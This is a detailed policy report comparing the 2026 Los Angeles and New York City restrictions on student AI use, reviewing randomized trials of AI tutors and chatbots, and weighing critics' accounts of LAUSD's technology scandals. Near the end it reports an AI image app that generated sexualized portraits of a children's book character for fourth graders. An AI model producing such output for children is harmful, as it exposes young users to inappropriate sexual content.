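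Brady said AI would be removed from Amira, a digital reading tutor used in 222 schools, and from products made by the publisher HMH. But HMH said its elementary reading curriculum had no student-facing AI, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Brady did not say directly whether Google's Gemini would also be removed, though advocates who had met with city officials said they were told it would be.

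Neither the mayor's announcement nor the school system's guidance mentions a web filter like the one in Los Angeles. New York mainly controls which products schools may buy and use. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the rules. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reported that Michael Mulgrew, who leads the city's teachers' union, wanted the city to "start at the source" instead of leaving teachers to check software themselves. Samuels conceded to Gould's station, WNYC, that schools might have more AI tools than the city had found, partly because companies add AI to existing products through updates.

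### What high school students can use

Every New York high school student has to complete two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its risks and its biases. Students in career programs, such as computer science, can use the AI tools their coursework requires under a teacher's supervision. Most other AI use in high school has to take place in one of five pilots:

- Quill helps students in English classes read closely and support a claim with evidence. The limit is 15 minutes a week.
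- Edia coaches students through math problems step by step and asks them to explain their reasoning. They can use it for 20 minutes a week, in class only.
- Brisk Teaching gives guided practice on texts or videos that the teacher chooses, for 10 to 20 minutes once or twice a week.
- Playlab offers AI applications made for particular assignments, and students also check the output for bias. The limits are 45 minutes a week and two assignments a term.
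- Intel AI-Ready Schools has students identify a problem in their community and develop an AI solution over a semester. They use it for one class period a week.

These limits come from the mayor's announcement and from New York City Public Schools' guidance, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The two sources don't quite match. The guidance is also inconsistent about Brisk. It allows 20 to 40 minutes a week, but the sessions it describes add up to 30 minutes at most.

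These are small amounts of time. A student who used Quill every week of a 36-week school year would spend nine hours on it. The guidance also allows each student to take part in only one pilot.

New York City capped the pilots at 50,000 students, about 17% of its high schoolers by Chalkbeat's count. It may not get near that number, because each high school can have at most five pilot classes. With 30 students in a class, the city would need more than 330 schools to reach the cap. On 9 September, the day before classes began, it was still deciding which schools would participate.

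Mamdani said that none of the five programs was a chatbot, but Gould reported that some include chatbots that help with reading, math and grammar. The mayor probably meant general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, and his statement is true only in that sense.

Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who campaigns for caution about AI, called the pilots a "gift" to the technology industry. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, told Mills Rodrigo that the restrictions should also cover high schoolers, because teenagers may use chatbots as therapy. The ban on companion chatbots addresses part of that worry, at least at school. Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed the career programs and wanted the city to expand them later.

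### Exceptions, teachers and screen time

New York's moratorium does not apply to assistive technology that the city must provide under the legally required plans of students with disabilities. The guidance goes further and protects other tools that these students and English learners need to take part in class, such as Hello App, which the city's Education Department created to translate between teachers and students or their parents.

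Brady's example for students with disabilities was software that tracks their eyes so they can type. Eye tracking doesn't have to involve generative AI, so this is really an exception to the screen-time limits. The example still shows that officials had thought about particular students before they announced the rules.

Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, criticized New York City's policy as a blanket ban "without exceptions" through middle school. That description is wrong, and the policy still appears to allow one of the uses he defended, teachers generating lessons for parents to use at home. His objection about faster feedback on students' assignments is stronger, because such feedback could violate the city's ban on grading with AI.

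Teachers can use approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages. They can't use AI to grade work, monitor behavior, write special education plans or counsel students. AI also can't make decisions about placement, promotion or graduation. Samuels said none of this had changed since the city's first guidance in March.

New York City bars students through second grade from using individual devices in class, with some exceptions. For grades 3 to 8, it only recommends screen-time limits, which are 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. It gives no figure for high school. Clancy called these "easily ignored recommendations" in a statement to Education Week (2026).

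For middle school, New York's figure comes to 225 minutes a week, well under the 360 that Los Angeles will allow from January. But the Los Angeles figure is a maximum that includes homework, while New York's is advice about class time, and a school that ignored it would not clearly be breaking a rule.

### How New York got there

After dropping its 2023 ban on ChatGPT, New York City went almost three years without citywide rules for AI in class. On 24 March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) published its first citywide guidance, which uses a traffic-light system, and invited comments until 8 May.

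The city prohibited red uses, such as grading and counseling, and approved green uses, such as scheduling and exploring lesson ideas. Yellow meant that principals and teachers should proceed with caution. Student use of AI for research and creative projects was yellow, according to GovTech's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*, so schools themselves would have made most decisions about how students used AI. Separate rules for elementary, middle and high schools were not ready.

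Several school and community boards had already called for a moratorium. The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of parents, teachers and students, wanted to keep AI out of classrooms for two years. Supporters of a moratorium rallied on 16 April, and by the end of the month the city had halted plans for a high school focused on AI (The Star, *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash*, 2026). Chalkbeat counted nearly 6,500 comments on the draft.

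Samuels conceded at an event in late May that "we missed the mark" and promised tighter limits for the youngest children, Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026) reports. In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter saying the guidance had not done enough to involve parents and teachers or protect student data, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). Officials had planned to finish the guidance that month but postponed it.

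City officials also knew little about how much AI their schools were using. Principals buy much of their own software, and at a council hearing in June officials struggled to say which schools had products with AI. In early July, Samuels asked principals to stop buying software until the guidance was final, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026). The request exempted software needed for legally required services or for opening schools. But many schools renew their programs every year, and one Manhattan principal complained that budgets and plans for the fall were already in place.

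The purchasing freeze ended on 2 September. Requests under $25,000 now need an extra review by the department's technology, legal and contracts staff.

When asked why he chose one year instead of the two advocates wanted, Mamdani said the city would look at the results and extend the policy if necessary. The coalition called the policy a "step in the right direction."

### The two policies side by side

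| | Los Angeles | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Grades covered | All | 2-K through eighth, with limited use in high school |
| Students affected | About 378,000 | Nearly 600,000 through eighth grade |
| High school access | None on district devices | Pilots for up to 50,000 students, career programs and two lessons a year about AI |
| Exceptions | None published | Students with disabilities, English learners and career programs |
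| Teachers | Can use AI on district devices | Can use approved AI for planning and routine tasks, but not for grading or counseling |
| Personal devices | No AI policy yet for other devices, though network rules apply at school | Statewide phone ban at school; no block at home, but cheating with AI counts as plagiarism |
| Screen limits | No devices through first grade, then maximums for every grade, in stages to January 2027 | No individual devices through second grade, then recommendations through eighth |
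| Who decided | Senior administrators, without a board vote | The mayor and the chancellor |
| Publicity | Officials disclosed the block at a committee meeting three weeks into the school year | A press conference and written guidance eight days before classes |
| Review | Three school board members, with recommendations due by the end of the school year | A coalition of students, parents, educators and others, with a report due in April 2027 |

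### What the differences mean

News From The States described New York's approach as "similar but less broad," and Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* called the Los Angeles block "even broader." The Los Angeles block does cover more grades, but New York's moratorium covers more students, even without counting high schools.

High schools widen the gap. If 50,000 students are 17% of New York's high schoolers, the city has about 294,000, and at least 244,000 will not be in a pilot. Some of those can use AI in a career program or under an exception. The rest are not allowed to use it in class, so New York probably restricts more than twice as many students as Los Angeles.

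The Los Angeles block covers only district devices, while New York's rule covers the software students use for school and extends to outside organizations that teach in school buildings during the school day. As written, New York's rule bars a sixth-grade teacher from having the class share a chatbot on a personal tablet. The Los Angeles block, as officials described it, would not prevent this, although the older ban on AI for children under 13 should.

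A filter is easier to enforce than written guidance, though, because it works even if the teacher hasn't read the policy. New York depends on about 1,600 schools to apply its guidance, on principals to request the right products, and on companies to disclose what their updates contain. In the first months, Los Angeles probably did better at keeping standalone chatbots off school laptops, while New York explained much more clearly to teachers and parents what they were allowed to do.

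New York's process was also more open. Parents could read a draft in March, comment on it and see their objections change the result. But New York did not invite comment on the September version, and a reporter got the main points the night before from four anonymous sources (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). The AI Moratorium Coalition still wants parents, teachers and students to have a say in whatever replaces that version.

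The pilots are New York's main advantage for next year's decision, since a district that blocks AI for everyone can't learn much about how its own students would use it. But the pilots may not produce good evidence. High schools apply to join, so participants are likely to be more enthusiastic than average and may have stronger technology staff. Fifteen minutes a week is also very little time to change a student's reading, and a weak result could mean either that the tool doesn't work or that students barely used it. To get good evidence, the city would need to compare pilot classes with similar classes that don't have the tool.

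Samuels promised "real monitoring built in from day one." According to the guidance in late October, the school system was still developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots and forming the coalition that has to report in April. If classes start using the tools before the city has measured how they do without them, the results will be hard to interpret.

### The same 16-year-old in both cities

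Mamdani justified setting different rules for high school students by comparing AI to cooking. He said a 6-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove safely, but a 16-year-old is mature enough to learn. Los Angeles makes no distinction between high school students and younger ones on its devices.

In Los Angeles, the tenth-grader writing an essay on the causes of the First World War won't be able to open any chatbot on a district laptop.

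A New York tenth-grader probably won't have a chatbot for this essay either. Quill is for English classes and Edia is for math. If the history class joined the Brisk pilot, the student might spend ten minutes on guided practice with a text about the alliances of 1914. An AI tool might prompt the student to explain the evidence better, but the activity isn't meant to produce the essay. Without a pilot or a career program, the student's AI education for the year is the two lessons, which total 90 minutes, so most 16-year-olds will learn about AI in school without getting to use it there.

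At home, the Los Angeles and New York students can both use a phone to ask ChatGPT for a full draft. If the New York student hands it in and the teacher can prove that AI wrote it, the punishments are the same as for plagiarism, from a meeting with parents to suspension. Teachers told Gothamist that AI use is hard to prove. Samuels said the department would work with schools on clearer ways to detect it and asked parents to help. The Los Angeles student has signed a promise to cite AI as a source.

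### New York since September

Mamdani said on 2 September that details of the disabled products would be sent out, but reporters got the list only after more than a month of requests. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026), published on 23 October, found that the list included widely used reading and math curriculums, student assessments and a chatbot the Education Department had developed.

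Several of the companies said their products didn't use the kind of AI the city had prohibited, and that they didn't know why they were on the list. The department answered that it was restricting AI features, not necessarily whole products, and was working with companies to see which features they could disable. A handful of companies said they had already disabled those features and had the city's permission to continue.

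Some companies have a commercial reason to play down their AI, but the dispute still suggests that the department listed at least one product before agreeing with the company on what the product did. This is not very surprising, since officials could say little about AI in schools in June. Los Angeles avoided this kind of dispute by blocking sites by category, but it has not given parents a list of affected products.

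By late November, New York had also scrapped a plan for a new technology school, according to a Chalkbeat headline. The school was most likely the AI-focused high school that the city put on hold in April.

Google's new terms for school search, which take effect in January, could cause another problem for New York, whose guidance does not permit software with student-facing generative AI through eighth grade. A search page with an AI summary at the top looks very much like such software, so New York may face the same choice as Los Angeles.

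### Other districts

Most American school districts have not banned student use of AI, but some may. Candidates for Chicago's school board pledged to support a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Voters have since chosen the city's first fully elected board, which could take up the idea. Janice Jackson, a former head of the Chicago schools, warned that broad bans could take useful tools away from English learners and students with special needs. In New York State, Assemblymember Robert Carroll has introduced a bill similar to New York City's policy.

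## Does the evidence support keeping students off AI at school?

The evidence supports part of the moratorium. High school students who practice with an unrestricted chatbot can score lower on a later exam than classmates who never had one. That is a good reason to keep such chatbots out of classwork. The case for blocking tutoring programs made for teenagers is weaker, because several recent trials found gains. Researchers know very little about how AI affects younger children, and nobody appears to have measured the effects of a district-wide block.

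### What supporters and critics argue

Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, wants a five-year ban on generative AI from preschool through high school. In *Welcoming LA Schools' Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026), its campaign director, David Monahan, urged schools everywhere to wait for proof that the technology is safe and teaches well. He said these products hinder learning, damage relationships between teachers and students, bring misinformation into lessons and worsen inequities.

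Asking for proof before children use AI tools is reasonable, but researchers can get that proof only if some classrooms use the tools, as in New York's pilots.

Cheating is the most concrete complaint, and Common Sense Media's test of Google's AI search supports it. But the test is more relevant to homework, which students mostly do where the filter doesn't apply, than to the moratorium.

Another worry is that children will grow attached to chatbots. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford University center that studies tutoring, cites survey data showing a rapid rise in young people using AI for emotional bonds. But a district can ban companion chatbots without banning AI math tutors, as New York did for its high schools.

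Education experts and students have had mixed reactions to the Los Angeles restrictions, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026), an EdSource story from October. A common objection to such bans is that students will need AI at college and work. This is plausible, but *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found no high-quality research on how to develop students' AI literacy. A ninth-grader also loses less preparation from a one-year pause than a senior does.

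Students without AI at home lose the most from the block, but access at school would not necessarily help them catch up. In one set of studies that Fesler and colleagues reviewed, chatbots widened the gap between college-level programming students who started with little knowledge and those who started with more.

Jing Lei, a Syracuse University professor who studies education technology, thinks that neither banning nor allowing a tool is enough without attention to how students use it. In Syracuse University's *Jing Lei Discusses AI Ban with Los Angeles Times* (2026), she warns that a ban can deny young children worthwhile lessons, and that even 20 minutes of AI use can be too long for older students if it is poorly planned. The trials mostly support her view.

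### What Stanford's reviews found

Fesler and colleagues reviewed 818 papers on AI in education, collected up to October 2025. Only 20 gave strong evidence of cause and effect, mostly from randomized trials, which assign the tool to people by chance. Fourteen of the 20 tested AI that students used themselves. Seven of those took place at universities, and seven involved high school students in Europe, Turkey and Brazil. None of the 14 took place in an American school or involved elementary-age children.

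The August 2026 tutoring brief is more skeptical of AI tutors than of AI in general. It rates human tutoring as highly effective but lists tutoring by AI alone as having "unknown effectiveness."

Much of the problem is that students don't use the software. Two trials in the brief tested an AI reading platform with elementary students in two school districts. When students worked alone, 40% to 47% never opened it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Check-ins from a person raised use, but reading scores did not improve. LA School Report described a boy who looked at Amira, the reading tutor whose AI New York has said it will remove, and never gave it a chance.

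Low use weakens the case for buying these tools and means that blocking them takes little away from most children, but it doesn't show that AI tutoring fails when students use it. In a study of 181,000 students on a math platform, differences between teachers, schools and districts explained 57% of the variation in use, so a tool that a teacher builds into lessons may do much better than one that students open on their own.

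The brief reports more promising results for AI that helps a human tutor. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American students, a program called Tutor CoPilot suggested what the tutor might ask next. Students whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. The moratorium probably allows this, since only the tutor uses the AI.

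### Better work with AI, lower scores without it

Students can do better work with a chatbot and still learn less. The best-known example is a trial in Turkey that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. About 1,000 high school students practiced math in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. One group used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, without restrictions. A second group used the same model set up as a tutor to give teacher-prepared hints without revealing the answer. A third group had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

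*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students with the unrestricted chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam. Students with the hint-giving tutor did about as well on the exam as those without AI.

Researchers usually compare such results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would lift an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the Turkish loss at 0.19 SD, or about five points on a 100-point exam. That is a moderate loss, though large for a few practice sessions.

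Other trials found a similar gap between assisted and unassisted work. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) studied 69 beginning programmers aged 10 to 17 and gave some of them an OpenAI coding model. Those students did far better than the others during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, but no better on a test right afterward. They were somewhat ahead a week later, though the study was too small to confirm that difference.

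*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a trial with 153 students learning mathematical proofs. Students who had earlier access to AI scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others. On the midterm, which they took without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others averaged 71.52, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Contractor and Reyes summarize a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which the loss in exam scores linked to AI use was mostly among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did equally well on exams.

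This comparison can't prove that rushing caused the loss, since students who rush may differ in other ways. But it fits the common-sense explanation that students learn less when they skip the work. It also raises a problem for the moratorium, because rushed homework is the behavior a filter on school laptops is least able to prevent.

### Trials that found students learned more

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, a commercial AI tutor, in English secondary schools, mostly with students aged 13 to 15. Half the students were assigned a 30-minute science activity on Medly each week for four weeks. The others spent the same time reviewing the topic with any other materials they chose, including other software.

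On a final 35-mark test, the Medly group averaged 13.95 and the others 11.39, a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. There was no clear sign that poorer students gained less.

This is a good result with some serious weaknesses. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 285 never took the second, and more of those students were in the comparison group. The test closely followed the topics students had reviewed, which tends to produce larger effects than a standardized exam. Harrison and colleagues call the findings preliminary, which seems right.

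A larger trial in Sierra Leone included 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 math classes. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which is meant to guide students through a problem, in about half their weekly lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that students in those classes gained 0.258 standard deviations and that 69% of the students used the feature. Students took the final test without AI.

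Google makes Gemini and has an interest in the result, though it registered its plans before the trial. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the students came from 12 schools in one district. The gain may not carry over to Los Angeles, where students have different teaching and more digital materials.

Even if Los Angeles lifted the moratorium, the coming middle school limit of 60 minutes per subject would rule out the schedule Google asked teachers to follow, which was 12 hours over eight weeks, or 90 minutes a week in one subject. Medly's 30 minutes a week would fit.

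In a Nigerian trial, 759 secondary students used Microsoft's Copilot to study English in after-school sessions led by teachers. They gained 0.24 standard deviations on an English test and 0.21 on the school's regular exam. Some of this gain may come from the extra time on English rather than from the chatbot.

Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 trials that compared students who had used AI with students who hadn't, on later tests taken without it. The average gain, including the loss in the Turkish trial, was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. But only five of the trials involved school-age students, and the average combines AI tutors with ordinary chatbots, so a school board can't use it to decide which tools to allow.

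*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports another trial, which compared two versions of an AI tutor. Students whose tutor adapted the order of problems to them scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam than students who got a fixed order. Because both groups had an AI tutor, the trial does not show whether either group learned more than it would have without one.

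Recent results with adults are encouraging too. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD on exams designed to prevent AI use, mostly with pen and paper. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a graduate admissions test. But adults studying for the GRE are unusually motivated, and these trials provide little evidence about whether a ten-year-old would keep working.

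### Essays and critical thinking

In its September story on the backlash, Axios described research linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. The research was probably a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, who had 55 university students and staff write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Afterward, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not quote from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. The researchers also recorded less brain activity in the ChatGPT group.

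The quotation test measured memory, and people can forget an essay they barely wrote without losing the ability to think. No children took part. The study is a reasonable warning about letting a chatbot write the essay, but weak evidence for a ban that also covers AI tutors.

Stadler and colleagues (2024) tested reasoning more directly. They gave 91 German university students 20 minutes to research a scientific question and write a recommendation. Students who used ChatGPT found the task easier than those who used Google, but made worse arguments.

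Contractor and Reyes found nearly the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test right afterward and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the later result is less certain and could be due to chance. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were also somewhat better, especially in their use of evidence.

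How students used the chatbot seemed to matter. Most asked it to explain things, and they were still ahead a week later. The seven who had it write the essay got much better marks at first, but that advantage was gone in the second session. With so few students, this is a hint at most.

Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that widespread AI use will improve learning. The students in their study had a fixed amount of time and little else to do with it, while a teenager at home can use a chatbot to finish early and do something more fun.

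Students are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Middlebury students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured gain was 3.9. In a trial with 344 students in England aged 14 and 15, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) found that students preferred using a chatbot to taking notes but understood and remembered less when they used only the chatbot. The Los Angeles AI committee should allow for such misjudgments when it reads the district's survey.

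### Which trials involved children, and which models they used

The table lists the main trials with school-age students. Details of the trials in Turkey and Nigeria, the reading trial in England and the programming trial come from Fesler and colleagues and from Contractor and Reyes.

| Trial | Students | AI tested | Result on a later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, math | About 1,000 in high school | GPT-4 | Loss of 0.19 SD with the unrestricted chatbot, no change with the tutor |
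| England, reading | 344, aged 14 and 15 | GPT-3.5 | Less learning than with note-taking |
| Programming beginners | 69, aged 10 to 17 | OpenAI Codex | No change at first, possible gain after a week |
| Nigeria, English | 759 in secondary school | Microsoft Copilot | Gain of 0.24 SD |
| England, science | 644 who finished, mostly 13 to 15 | Medly, built on unnamed language models | Gain of 0.33 SD |
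| Sierra Leone, math | 1,763 enrolled, grades 7 and 8 | Gemini's Guided Learning, 2025 version | Gain of 0.26 SD |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Codex are long out of date. Even the Sierra Leone trial, which finished collecting data in December 2025 according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public database of economics trials, tested a version of Gemini that is about a year old. Current models make fewer mistakes and should explain a math problem better. They are also better at doing a student's homework, so the warning from the Turkish trial still applies. Students in that trial did worse on the exam after getting more help with practice.

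The newer trials in the table had more positive results, but this doesn't prove that better models caused the gains. The newer trials mostly tested tutors with a planned activity, while the older ones often gave students a plain chatbot. A trial would have to compare an old model and a new one in the same classes to separate the two explanations.

Only students 13 and over lost a permission in September, and they are the group for whom the evidence best supports some supervised use. Keeping younger children off these tools is easy to defend while there is so little research on that age group. A rule that blocked general chatbots but let teachers try a tested AI tutor with students 13 and over would fit these trials better than blocking everything.

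Fesler and colleagues found little evidence on emotional health and none on students with individual education plans. Most of the trials lasted from one session to one semester, so they can't show what several years of chatbot use does to a child's reading or writing.

### Does a school block change how much AI students use?

No study in either Stanford review tested keeping students off AI at school. The trials compare students who have an AI tool with students who don't, at least during the lesson. Neither group in a typical trial matches a Los Angeles student under the moratorium, who has no chatbot on a school laptop but may have several on a phone.

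Students' total AI use could fall if they mainly turned to AI because it was on the laptop in front of them. It could stay about the same if they wait until they get home. The block could also make the mix of tools worse, since students who can't use an AI tutor that gives hints at school can still use their phones to get answers from a chatbot. This last possibility is a guess, but the Turkish results make it worth checking.

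The district's records can't show whether students are using AI less, because its software logs only what they do on district devices. A drop in recorded use could also mean that students have switched to their phones. The AI committee could survey students anonymously about how often they use AI for schoolwork and on which device. A survey before the block began would have been much better, but asking the same questions in the fall and spring could at least show whether use is changing.

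Researchers would need a comparison group to tell whether the block affects learning. Los Angeles Unified blocked every grade at once, so the schools it runs can't provide one. Independent charter schools in the same neighborhoods could, since the moratorium probably doesn't cover their computers. Researchers could compare how test scores changed in the two groups, after allowing for differences that existed before the block.

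The district's new screen-time limits take effect in the same school year as its limits on student AI use. If reading scores in district schools rise next spring, it will be very hard to tell whether students benefited from losing chatbots or from spending less time on screens.

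## What do Diane Ravitch and other critics say about the district's past?

Ravitch (2026) devoted one sentence of *Los Angeles School District Limits AI in Classrooms* to the district's record and did not say that the record led to the AI limits. Some other critics say it did. The scandals probably helped the parents who campaigned against classroom technology, but the officials who set the limits gave other reasons. A district can mishandle a contract whether or not the product would have helped students learn.

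### Ravitch's post

Diane Ravitch is a historian of education who was an assistant secretary of education under President George H. W. Bush. She once supported charter schools and test-based accountability, but later turned against them and became one of the best-known critics of running schools like a market. Her blog has a category for posts about "corporate reformers."

Ravitch published the post on 4 September, two days after the AI committee met. She welcomes the limits as the latest result of parents pushing back against technology that research shows to be harmful. The research on AI is more mixed than she suggests, since several recent trials of tutoring programs found gains.

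Most of the post is about AI itself. Ravitch finds it useful for looking up facts, such as who won the presidency in 1920, but has found mistakes in its answers. When she asked for a state's scores on NAEP, the national school tests, the chatbot equated "proficient" with grade level, though the NAEP standard is higher. It acknowledged the error when she corrected it.

Her more serious objection is that AI is "a shortcut to learning, like copying an answer from an encyclopedia," but without the encyclopedia's fact-checking. She calls handing in an AI-written essay cheating. The Turkish math trial supports her on unrestricted chatbots. Her objection would hold even if chatbots stopped making mistakes, but it applies less well to an AI tutor that withholds the answer.

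In one sentence about the district's past, Diane Ravitch refers to a "checkered history with technology," including huge purchases of laptops for every student and "allegations of payoffs by vendors." She names no vendor, official or year.

Ravitch then quotes a New York Times story by Dana Goldstein, who thought the Los Angeles and New York decisions both seemed to respond to a parents' movement against screens in childhood. Goldstein also reported that the block covers the chatbot helpers in Google Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Slides, which local reports had left unclear. Nick Melvoin, who had not objected at the committee meeting, questioned whether a complete ban was wise for older teenagers.

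### Which cases she could mean

Three episodes could lie behind her sentence:

- In 2013 the district set out to give every student an iPad. The FBI investigated how it awarded the contracts, and the investigation ended without charges, as Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*, reported.
- In 2023 the district approved a deal of about $6 million with AllHere, the startup that built the chatbot Ed. The school board later accused Alberto Carvalho of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from the company, according to Dale, in *Newly-released letters show LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned*. His lawyers answered that the district's earlier inquiries had cleared him of misconduct. Prosecutors had not charged him as of July 2026.
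- Between 2018 and 2022 a contractor received more than $22 million, mainly for work on the district's student data system. Prosecutors allege that a district employee illegally helped it win the contracts, LAist reported. The district has sued to get the money back, and in May 2026 Education Week (2026) still described the accusations as allegations.

"Payoffs" fits the records contracts best, though they were not for laptops, because the district's lawsuit accuses the former employee of laundering money siphoned from those contracts.

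The phrase "a laptop for every student" fits the district's distribution of devices during the pandemic better than the iPad program, since iPads are tablets. Melvoin said in April that "six years ago, we sent every kid in L.A. home with a device," Yu reported. The sentence that mentions laptops combines allegations about different contracts, so a reader could easily misread it as saying that vendors bribed officials to buy them.

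### Peter Greene's longer version

Peter Greene, a retired English teacher, had given a fuller account in April, three days after the board voted to limit screen time. His Curmudgucation blog post *Los Angeles Resolves To Reduce Student Screen Time* (2026) starts with the iPads. He wrote that John Deasy, then the superintendent, made a "cozy deal" with Apple and the publisher Pearson and lost his job over it. That is Greene's opinion of the purchase. The FBI examined it, but no one was charged, and Deasy denied doing anything improper.

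Greene then says that in 2017 the district decided to buy a batch of software, including a program recommended for its success in Uruguay. He gives the price as "$80 or $90" and presumably meant millions. He also misdates the iPad program, which began in 2013, not 2014, and the district's phone ban, which took effect in 2025, not 2015. He leaves out the pandemic laptops and Ed, which had collapsed less than two years before he wrote.

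He finds it ironic that a district known for "boneheaded tech moves" became the first major one to cut back on screens. The explanation he finds believable is the phone ban. Once students had to put their phones away, it was easier to notice that they were using school iPads for YouTube and games in the same way. Although his account is mostly about the district's bad purchases, he does not claim that they caused the change.

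### Bad purchases, payments and influence

Few people dispute that the iPad program and the chatbot went badly. Even DigiLearn's 2024 paper *Los Angeles Unified and AI*, which defended taking risks on young companies, called the chatbot's developer, AllHere, a bad bet and said it wasn't nearly ready.

The laptops bought during the pandemic are harder to call a failure, since students needed them to attend school. Melvoin criticizes how schools have used screens since then, estimating that few Los Angeles classrooms use them in ways that benefit learning (Gecker, 2026, *America's tech-filled classrooms are facing a backlash against school-assigned devices*).

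In *Alberto Carvalho*, a hostile essay, the Los Angeles parent Wooden blames the former superintendent for much of the problem. He argues that Carvalho's enthusiasm for classroom technology showed poor judgment, whatever investigators conclude about AllHere. It is fair to treat these as separate issues. But Wooden also credits Carvalho with providing every student with a device, which the district had done in 2020, two years before Carvalho arrived.

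The claim that vendors paid officials is more serious and much less settled. Parents' broader complaints about corporate influence don't depend on it, because companies can influence schools without breaking any law. When the April resolution passed, Schools Beyond Screens called for an approach "not guided by Big Tech talking points" (Langreo and Prothero, 2026, *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*). Wooden objected that Carvalho's AI task force included Google's education arm and groups with technology-company funding.

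Other objections are about money. Sandra Martinez Roe, one of the parents who later thanked the AI committee, told Langreo and Prothero that the district should pay for nurses, therapists and teaching assistants instead of AI. *LAUSD's AI misstep shows what happens when technology comes before students* (2026), a Daily Bruin column by UCLA student Ivy Kim, made a similar argument two weeks before the moratorium became public. Kim wrote that the chatbot was hardly a necessity, "whether it was fraudulent or not," when the district was planning deep cuts to a program for Black students.

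But the chatbot was a small expense for a district this size. The district paid $3 million for it, according to Education Week, or about $8 for each of its 378,000 students. Gecker reports that the teachers' union counts $1.6 billion in education technology contracts, so savings on that scale would have to come from ordinary software and devices. Blocking ChatGPT doesn't save the district money, because students can use it for free.

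### Did the scandals lead to the AI limits?

The parents' campaign is the best evidence that they helped. *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Star, reported that parents' concerns escalated after the chatbot scandal. The scandal prompted Schools Beyond Screens to start a petition, Get Big Tech Off Kids' Desks, asking the district to audit its recent technology contracts. More than 1,000 people had signed by late April, when the board ordered a public report on those contracts as part of its screen-time resolution. The chatbot's failure therefore very likely helped bring about that report.

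Its connection to the AI block is much weaker. Administrators said they were acting in the spirit of the June screen-time vote, and neither Blume nor Dale reported any official mentioning a past scandal. Board members also gave other reasons for their own votes. In the LAUSD announcement of the April vote, Melvoin said the district had shelved its limits on screen time during Covid and now had to "recalibrate."

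Tanya Ortiz Franklin, who helped draft the resolution, gave her reasons in Chalkbeat's *LAUSD to limit classroom screen time for elementary students*. She had noticed how strongly screens attracted her two small children. On classroom visits, students seemed less engaged and talked less about what they were learning. She and Melvoin had also read *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller about phones and childhood, and parents kept pressing the board. She did not mention iPad contracts or AllHere.

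Officials have an obvious reason not to bring up scandals, so their silence doesn't settle the matter. But the parents' group began with a different grievance. Lila Byock's son was once penalized for not having his iPad in gym class, according to OPB's *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026). When she asked his school why it used screens so much, the school said, in effect, that it had the devices left over from Covid.

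Parents also complained about AI itself. The Star reported that fourth graders were assigned an AI app to make portraits of Pippi Longstocking, the children's book character, and it generated sexualized images. The district said it had reviewed how classrooms used the tool and worked with the company on stronger content controls. The incident is a much better reason to restrict student AI use than an old iPad contract, but officials don't appear to have cited it in September either.

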